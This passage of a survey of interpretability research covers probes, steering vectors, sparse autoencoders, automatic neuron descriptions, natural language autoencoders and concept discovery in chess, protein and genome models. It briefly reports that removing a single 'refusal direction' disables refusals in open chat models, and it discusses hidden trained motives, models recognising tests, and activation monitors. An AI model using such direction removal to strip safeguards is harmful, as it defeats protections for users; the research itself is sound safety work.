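comes close to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their activation vectors. In the language model BERT, these distances recovered 82.5% of the links. Simply linking neighbouring words recovered 48.9%, and the same probe on a network with random weights recovered 59.8%.

To estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave every distinct word a random label that stays the same in all sentences, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "runs" always 3. The language model cannot have encoded these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The measure they proposed is

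$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with about 97% accuracy from the first layer of the language model ELMo. On the random labels, the linear probe reached about 71% and the probe with a hidden layer about 93%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, were therefore roughly 26 and 4 percentage points. The probe with a hidden layer could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but considerably more selective on its second, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

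Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the property the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property.

### Directions for truth

Since 2022, researchers have paid particular attention to directions that separate true statements from false ones, partly because they could also use them to change what a model writes. This is called steering. At each step, the user adds a vector to the model's activations. In Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, the activations $f(x)$ become

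$$f(x) + \alpha \sigma \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the steering vector, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The best version of $\eta$ comes from pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. It is the average of the differences $f(c_i^T) - f(c_i^F)$, scaled to length 1.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains why averaging the differences between true and false answers should work. The paper mainly proves conditions under which data determine a concept, but it also applies its framework to steering. If truth corresponds to a direction $a$, then all true answers have about the same value along $a$, and so do all false ones. The difference between a true answer and a false one therefore contains about the same step along $a$ in every pair, plus whatever else distinguishes the two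 answers. Suppose $a$ is (1, 0) and three pairs differ by (1, 0.6), (1, −0.4) and (1, −0.2). The average is (1, 0), because the second entries cancel.

The other differences cancel only if they vary from pair to pair. If true answers are consistently longer, steering changes length too, just as a pattern-based CAV for stripes also captures brightness when the striped images are brighter.

Rajendran and colleagues also let the vector depend on the question. Their version gives more weight to training pairs that resemble the current text $x$:

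$$\eta(x) = \sum_i \langle \lambda(x), \lambda(c_i^F) \rangle \, \big(f(c_i^T) - f(c_i^F)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. Because the weights are dot products, the sum equals a fixed matrix times $\lambda(x)$, so the user can compute the matrix once in advance. This is why they call the method steering matrices. They tested it on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people answer wrongly:

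| Direction | Accuracy | Prediction error on text | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Random | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Weights of a probe | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference of averages | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without labels by requiring that a statement and its negation receive opposite answers. The difference of averages did better than a probe's weights, which fits the earlier finding that such weights can point the wrong way. But the table also shows that the two most accurate methods changed the model's other predictions most and made it worse at predicting text. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the extra 0.7 points from steering matrices amount to about six questions. Rajendran and colleagues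 called the experiment a proof of concept.

Later work made it clearer when a direction for truth fails. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activations of a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy". A direction learned only from ordinary statements is $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$, and the dot product of the two directions is $\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$. If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this is negative, and the direction marks true negated statements as false. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. This explains why earlier truth probes had failed on negations, and it shows how varied the pairs must be for the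 averaging argument to hold.

Differences of averages have worked better for some other concepts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. Removing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Results for other behaviours were less reliable. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

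### Millions of directions

Unlike steering vectors and probes, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained them on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The set they studied most had 4,096 directions, eight times the number of neurons. It included separate directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. No single neuron corresponded to the Arabic direction. When the researchers held a direction at a high value, the model wrote the matching kind of text.

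*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with up to 34 million directions. One direction was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held this direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other directions were active on flattery, descriptions of deception and errors in computer code.

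The set of directions was incomplete despite its size. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest autoencoder had directions for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that autoencoder's 34 million directions were never active. The examples show that some directions have a clear meaning and affect the output, but not how well the whole set describes the model or whether a simpler method would have found the same concepts.

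### Tests against simple baselines

Researchers began to make that comparison systematically in 2025. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, uses 500 concepts from the labels of published autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2. It measures how well each method detects a concept in text and steers the model towards it. For detection, the difference of averages had an AUC of about 0.94 (0.5 is chance), compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoders.

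In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, the difference of averages about 0.24, and the autoencoders under 0.2. The difference of averages was good at detecting concepts, but it was not much better than the autoencoders at steering.

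Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that should favour autoencoders. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples, wrong labels, unequal classes or a shift between training and test data. Classifiers based on an autoencoder's directions performed best on some datasets. But when they chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, adding the autoencoder to the candidates did not consistently improve performance. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, cite a similar result by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

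In a third test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether readable directions reflect what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights, and the two sets received similar automatic interpretability scores. This can happen because even random layers preserve which word they received, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a word and a describer can name it. Directions from trained models tended to be more abstract, but the usual scores did not reflect this.

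In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Versions with fixed random directions or activation patterns scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data, ordinary autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true directions.

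Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) defended sparse autoencoders in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, arguing that earlier tests had steered with the wrong directions. A direction that is active on texts about a concept may not make the model write about that concept. When they kept only directions with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with trained methods. AxBench's results partly support this argument, because choosing a direction with labelled examples instead of its published description raised the detection score to about 0.9.

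Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the other reply in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When a benchmark names the concept in advance, other methods can learn it from labelled examples or instructions, which removes the main reason for using an autoencoder. This is a fair objection to AxBench and the 113 datasets, but it does not answer the tests with random weights, which are about discovery. If a model with random weights produces equally readable directions, a user needs further evidence that a newly discovered concept is one the model learned.

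Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are already readable, objects that autoencoders lead researchers to study an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a move from ambitious reverse engineering towards practical safety problems, with experiments to measure progress.

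### Letting one model describe another

Neither neurons nor autoencoder directions come with names, and there are far too many for people to label. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the work to GPT-4, at that time the company's strongest language model. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* describes a procedure with three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
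2. GPT-4 receives only the description and new passages, and predicts the activation on each token from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 2, 0 and 8 on the words "they come and go". From the description "the word go", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.97. From "verbs of movement", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.76. A description that is too broad therefore scores lower, provided the test passages include words such as "come".

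The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that the description is poor, or that the simulator misused a good description. Feldhus and Kopf warn that high scores may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns. They also note that descriptions change with the prompt and with the model that writes them.

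Later researchers replaced the numerical predictions with simpler questions. Paulo and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether a given text would activate the neuron or direction. Other measures compare activations on texts that fit the description with activations on texts that do not. They test whether the neuron stays inactive on unrelated texts and whether the description covers everything that activates it. As in vision, a description based on the texts that activate the neuron most strongly often leaves out other things that activate it.

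These scores test only what activates a neuron. In output-based measures, an evaluator switches the neuron on and checks whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. This can explain a neuron whose inputs look unrelated, like the one that makes "John" more likely. Feldhus and Kopf consider such causal tests the most rigorous, but most automatic measures are still correlational.

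Researchers rely on human judgement less in this field than in other language research, partly because labelling everything a polysemantic neuron responds to is slow and ambiguous. Feldhus and Kopf recommend a shared set of neurons and directions with agreed descriptions, so that researchers can compare methods on the same cases. Most of the work they surveyed covers only English models and texts. Automatically describing a whole circuit (a group of neurons that together carry out a task) in words was still an open problem.

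### Turning activations into text

Labels for neurons explain an activation vector only after someone has combined the labels of all its active parts. Other methods translate the whole vector into text. Several earlier ones trained a language model to answer questions about activations, which required examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement by training two modified copies of the language model under study to work together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a text $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Training minimises

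$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. As in a sparse autoencoder, a good score means that little information was lost on the way, but here the bottleneck is a few paragraphs of text.

This formula does not require the text to make sense, and without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of text passages. After this training, the rebuilt vectors explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training, which rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the two copies were not relying on a private code.

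Editing a text and rebuilding the vector from it gives a steering vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text for the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and words related to it, then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the texts about the system prompt, and steering with the result, made the model give an odd number more often. The second result is more convincing because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

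The texts have also helped researchers find causes of unexpected model behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, well before the answer began. This suggested that the training data included translated questions paired with untranslated answers, and the researchers later found such data.

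In another test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

The claim that the texts can show when a model represents its situation as a test without writing this down is harder to verify, because nobody can compare the texts with the model's actual belief. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the texts indicated this for 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. A conversation counted if at least one of 50 sampled texts mentioned a test. This rule makes positive results more likely, but it applied to the ordinary conversations too. Fraser-Taliente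 and colleagues also found that making tests more realistic lowered the rate, as expected if the measure works.

People can check the texts against the model's input, and the texts often describe it incorrectly. In Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people, places and other named things and 24% of claims about details. For example, a passage on Korean historical records might produce a claim about a specific source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and then confirm them by other means.

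An outside test suggests that the training objective itself does little to enforce truth. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller language model, in two versions. One began with ordinary summaries and the other with deliberately false ones:

| Initial summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before the final training stage | Plausible claims after it |
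|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one made hardly any plausible claims. In the ordinary version, training for better reconstruction lowered the share of plausible claims. One likely reason is that most of the useful information is in the last paragraph, which usually quotes the final token correctly. A system trained on that paragraph alone explained 67% of the variance. Training did remove irrelevant additions, such as a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, because they took up space without helping the reconstruction.

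These figures come from one small model and 20,000 documents. The texts for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, although that system explained less of the variance (61%), which also shows that better reconstruction can occur without more accurate texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, so the decline in the Qwen experiment may not be general.

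Another tool, the Jacobian lens, produces words instead of paragraphs. It reads concepts from a middle layer with a single linear map, made by averaging gradients over many positions in text. Noisy gradients at some positions spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a map for each group and learn how much weight to give each map. This mostly discards the groups with poor results. They also use layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. A list of words leaves less room for invented details than a paragraph does, but it doesn't show how the words are related.

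The demand for such tools has grown as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May 2026, natural language autoencoders still needed too much computation to do this at scale. Anthropic explained that they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, which ruled out reading a long conversation token by token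 or monitoring a whole training run. Anthropic also warned that the texts may contain made-up claims about a model's reasoning, which are harder to catch than errors about the input.

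## Concepts in chess, proteins, sound and other data (2021 to 2026)

Most image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so both could pick up human concepts from their training data. A network that learns a game only by playing against itself is a stricter test of whether networks form such concepts on their own. Hardly anyone can recognize a concept in a string of amino acids the way people see stripes in a photograph, so researchers studying protein and genome models compare what they find with databases of biological knowledge.

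### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. Given a position, its neural network outputs an expected result and a probability for each possible move. A tree search uses these to explore continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed the network for concepts that chess players use.

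They did not need people to label positions, because programmers had already written many chess concepts as formulas. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, computes scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including simple patterns such as having both bishops. They computed all these values for positions from 100,000 recorded human games, then trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations. Each layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so a penalty kept most of a probe's weights at zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

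$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's value in test position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer at many points during training. This included probing the raw input and the untrained network, two of the comparisons that probing needs. Many concepts were hard to decode from either, and remained hard to decode from the network until about step 32,000 of a million. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so layers. An earlier version by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reports an $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer onwards, after 64,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

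Some concepts, such as Stockfish's threat score, were easiest to decode in early layers and much harder in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Others, many of them about pawns, were never easy to decode. The probes could be the reason, because the penalty makes it harder to decode any concept that the network spreads over many activations.

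The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions where it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, the players were in the middle of an exchange and White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to look ahead a little.

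McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's expected result from a weighted sum of concept values to see how the concepts related to its evaluation of positions. Material received weight early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only around 32,000 steps. When the sum contained only the differences between the players' counts of each piece type, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps handled material better than the one at 16,000, and that later versions mainly improved in king safety. His assessment supports the timing that the weights suggest.

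These results don't prove that AlphaZero uses these concepts, since a probe may detect something that merely accompanies them. It is also difficult to change one concept in a position without changing others. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests of AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The tests used board positions to check whether AlphaZero could use a concept to win. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful concepts. But in 25% of the tests for concepts to avoid, it still played moves that could not affect the result, so strong play does not require every concept that people find useful.

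### Searching for concepts that human games lack

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players might not know. They assumed that a concept often explains why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations.

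For a given position, let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the line AlphaZero chose, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a line it rejected. The method looks for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) gives 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so it meets the condition. The vector (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, so it fails. In practice, each search uses several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by accident. A vector of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is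 reversed.

In a 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues checked the basic method on known concepts. When they pushed the network's activations along the vector for a known strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best on unseen positions. Unlike the earlier probes, this test provides evidence that the network uses such directions.

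Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, a large gap at that level. The researchers then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each vector, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line met the condition above. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

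The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and an equal number from human games through the network. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games could, however many were used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors.

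The novelty score compares how AlphaZero's network represents two samples of games. It can't show that no grandmaster knows a concept, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that almost any new chess concept will resemble known ones.

### What four grandmasters learned

The remaining concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

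| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

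The overall gain is 11 puzzles, an average of 0.85 per concept. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 whole puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be about two and a half times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the grandmasters improved, but weaker evidence than if the standard error were 0.12.

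It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers accept that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks that learned from random positions. A second set of new puzzles, on concepts the grandmasters had not studied, would have shown whether they had learned the specific concepts or only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four participants are too few to support more than that.

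*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a method related to the sparse autoencoder revealed tactical concepts in a chess transformer. A probe may pick up memorised openings instead of concepts. To address this risk, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) introduces 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

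### Protein features and a database of annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters. Protein language models learn to predict hidden letters in these strings, much as BERT predicts hidden words. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each of its six layers has 320 units, which the autoencoders expanded to 10,240 learned features.

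To find out what the features meant, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. They used 433 concepts, including binding sites and domains, which are sections of a protein that often have their own structure or function. Domains can be hundreds of amino acids long, and many features respond to only a few positions within them. One feature, for example, was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. An ordinary score would count it as missing almost 99% of the domain's amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

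$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct active positions}}{\text{all active positions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with a correct active position}}{\text{all domains}}$$

The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. With ordinary recall (0.011), the feature would score about 0.02, but under this rule it scores 1. The rule suits narrow features, but a feature with a high score may mark only part of the domain.

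A feature matched a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins:

| | Sparse autoencoder | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per layer | 10,240 | 320 |
| Matches in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

The first two rows make the autoencoder's advantage look larger than it is. It had 32 times as many candidate features as there were neurons, and in the best layer about 25% of them matched a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, because thousands of features could all match the same few annotations. But the autoencoder's extra features also gave it more chances to match different concepts.

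Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the procedure. Hundreds of the resulting features matched single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot. In language models, by contrast, Heap and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks. Checking features against annotations that depend on a protein's structure or function is therefore a stricter test than asking whether they are easy to describe.

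### When the database is wrong or silent

A database can replace a human rater only for concepts it covers. Swiss-Prot provided labels for fewer than 20% of the features across ESM-2's layers. The rest could be noise or represent biology that nobody has annotated.

Swiss-Prot also has gaps, so a feature that seems wrong may be right. One feature responded to a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern that certain proteins share. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein too. InterPro also lists a protein-cutting domain that a second feature had suggested. Both features correctly predicted missing labels, but they didn't reveal new biology, since InterPro already had the information. The InterPro entries show only that the pattern or domain is somewhere in the protein, not that it is where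 the feature was active. Simon and Zou used a third feature to propose new binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but these sites still need to be tested.

The language model Claude wrote descriptions of the unlabelled features from example proteins, then used them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. However, Claude also received Swiss-Prot's information about each protein, so this test was not independent of the database. MIT News reported that a group at MIT also used Claude to analyse its features, after expanding a protein model's 480 neurons to 20,000 nodes.

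An intervention can test a feature without annotations. Simon and Zou chose three features that respond to the amino acid glycine when it appears at every third position, as it does in collagen. They increased the activation of these features at a single glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers increased them. The model therefore uses the periodic features as their description suggests, at least in this simple case. Testing a feature for a complex function this way would require a method for recognising that function in the model's output.

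In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams, Bai and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on protein models and proposed using the features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Testing such hypotheses would take laboratory work.

### A virus detector in a genome model

Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, reported that a sparse autoencoder had found a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into the DNA of bacteria. The benchmark *LAMBDA* tested this feature on its own set of genomes and found that it was active only at prophages in some genomes, but noisy or active in unrelated places in others.

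After nearby activations were grouped, the feature detected prophages with an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2 to detect prophages reached 0.680. The feature did well, given that the autoencoder learned it without prophage labels. But a few clear examples would have given a misleading picture of its reliability, much as a unit's top images can in vision models.

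### Sound, brain signals and graphs

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) explains a sound classifier's decisions with audio, because people can often recognise a sound more easily by ear than on a chart. The method uses non-negative factorisation to split recordings into recurring sound patterns. A second network learns to predict, from the classifier's activations, when each pattern is present, and to approximate the classifier's output from those patterns. The listener then hears the original recording with the most relevant patterns emphasised. The explanation is only as faithful as the second network's approximation of the classifier.

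*Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) computed concept activation vectors for a network trained on electrical signals from the scalp. Some concepts came from recordings that other researchers had already labelled, and others from the part of the brain where the activity arose. The anatomical concepts had names even though most people could not identify the patterns by eye. These names were also more systematic than those in the heartbeat study by Achtibat and colleagues, where the description of one channel changed from passage to passage.

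In a graph, such as a molecule made of atoms and bonds, a concept can be a small arrangement of connected nodes. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapted ACE to networks that process graphs. It clustered the activation vectors of individual nodes and showed the surroundings of typical nodes in each cluster. To measure a cluster's coherence, it counted the nodes and edges that would have to be added or removed to turn one example into another. This measure needs no human rater, and the right concepts are already known for artificial graphs with planted shapes. For real molecules, a chemist still has to judge whether a recurring arrangement of atoms is meaningful.

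## Whether the concepts found are the right ones: proofs and user studies

Researchers can check a method's results on artificial data because they planted the concepts themselves. On real data, even when a method does well in its own tests, a different set of concepts might fit the same activations equally well, and a correct set might still not help the people who read it. Several theorems address the first problem, and user studies address the second.

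### Two descriptions of the same activations

Suppose a layer has two units, and three photographs of birds produce the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the concept values are the activations themselves, and a person might name them "wing length" and "tail length". With the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the values are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). The first photograph's activations, for example, are 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). Both pairs of directions reproduce all the activations exactly. The second pair's values can also be sensibly interpreted, as the bird's overall size and the difference between its wing and tail lengths.

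The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If $A = UV$ splits the activations into concept values $U$ and directions $V$, any invertible matrix $R$ gives another split with the same error:

$$A = UV = (UR^{-1})(RV)$$

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a method has found the right concepts. In tests by Beattie and colleagues, older methods reconstructed activations about as well as a basic sparse autoencoder but matched labelled objects much less well. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) found no component that clearly corresponded to toilets.

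Concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions leave only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as order and scale.

### What makes unlabelled concepts recoverable

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, studied this question for trained image networks. They assumed that the activations are $e = Dz$, where $z$ holds the true concept values and $D$ is an invertible square matrix. A method that outputs the directions $M$ succeeds if $Me$ equals $z$ up to order and scale. Four methods are guaranteed to succeed, each under its own conditions:

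| Method | What it searches for | What must be true of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions with uncorrelated values | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances and perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Directions with independent values | Independent, and at most one normally distributed |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Directions whose pixel gradients do not overlap | Each changes different pixels |
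| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Directions whose pixel gradients are perpendicular | Their effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary in relative strength between images |

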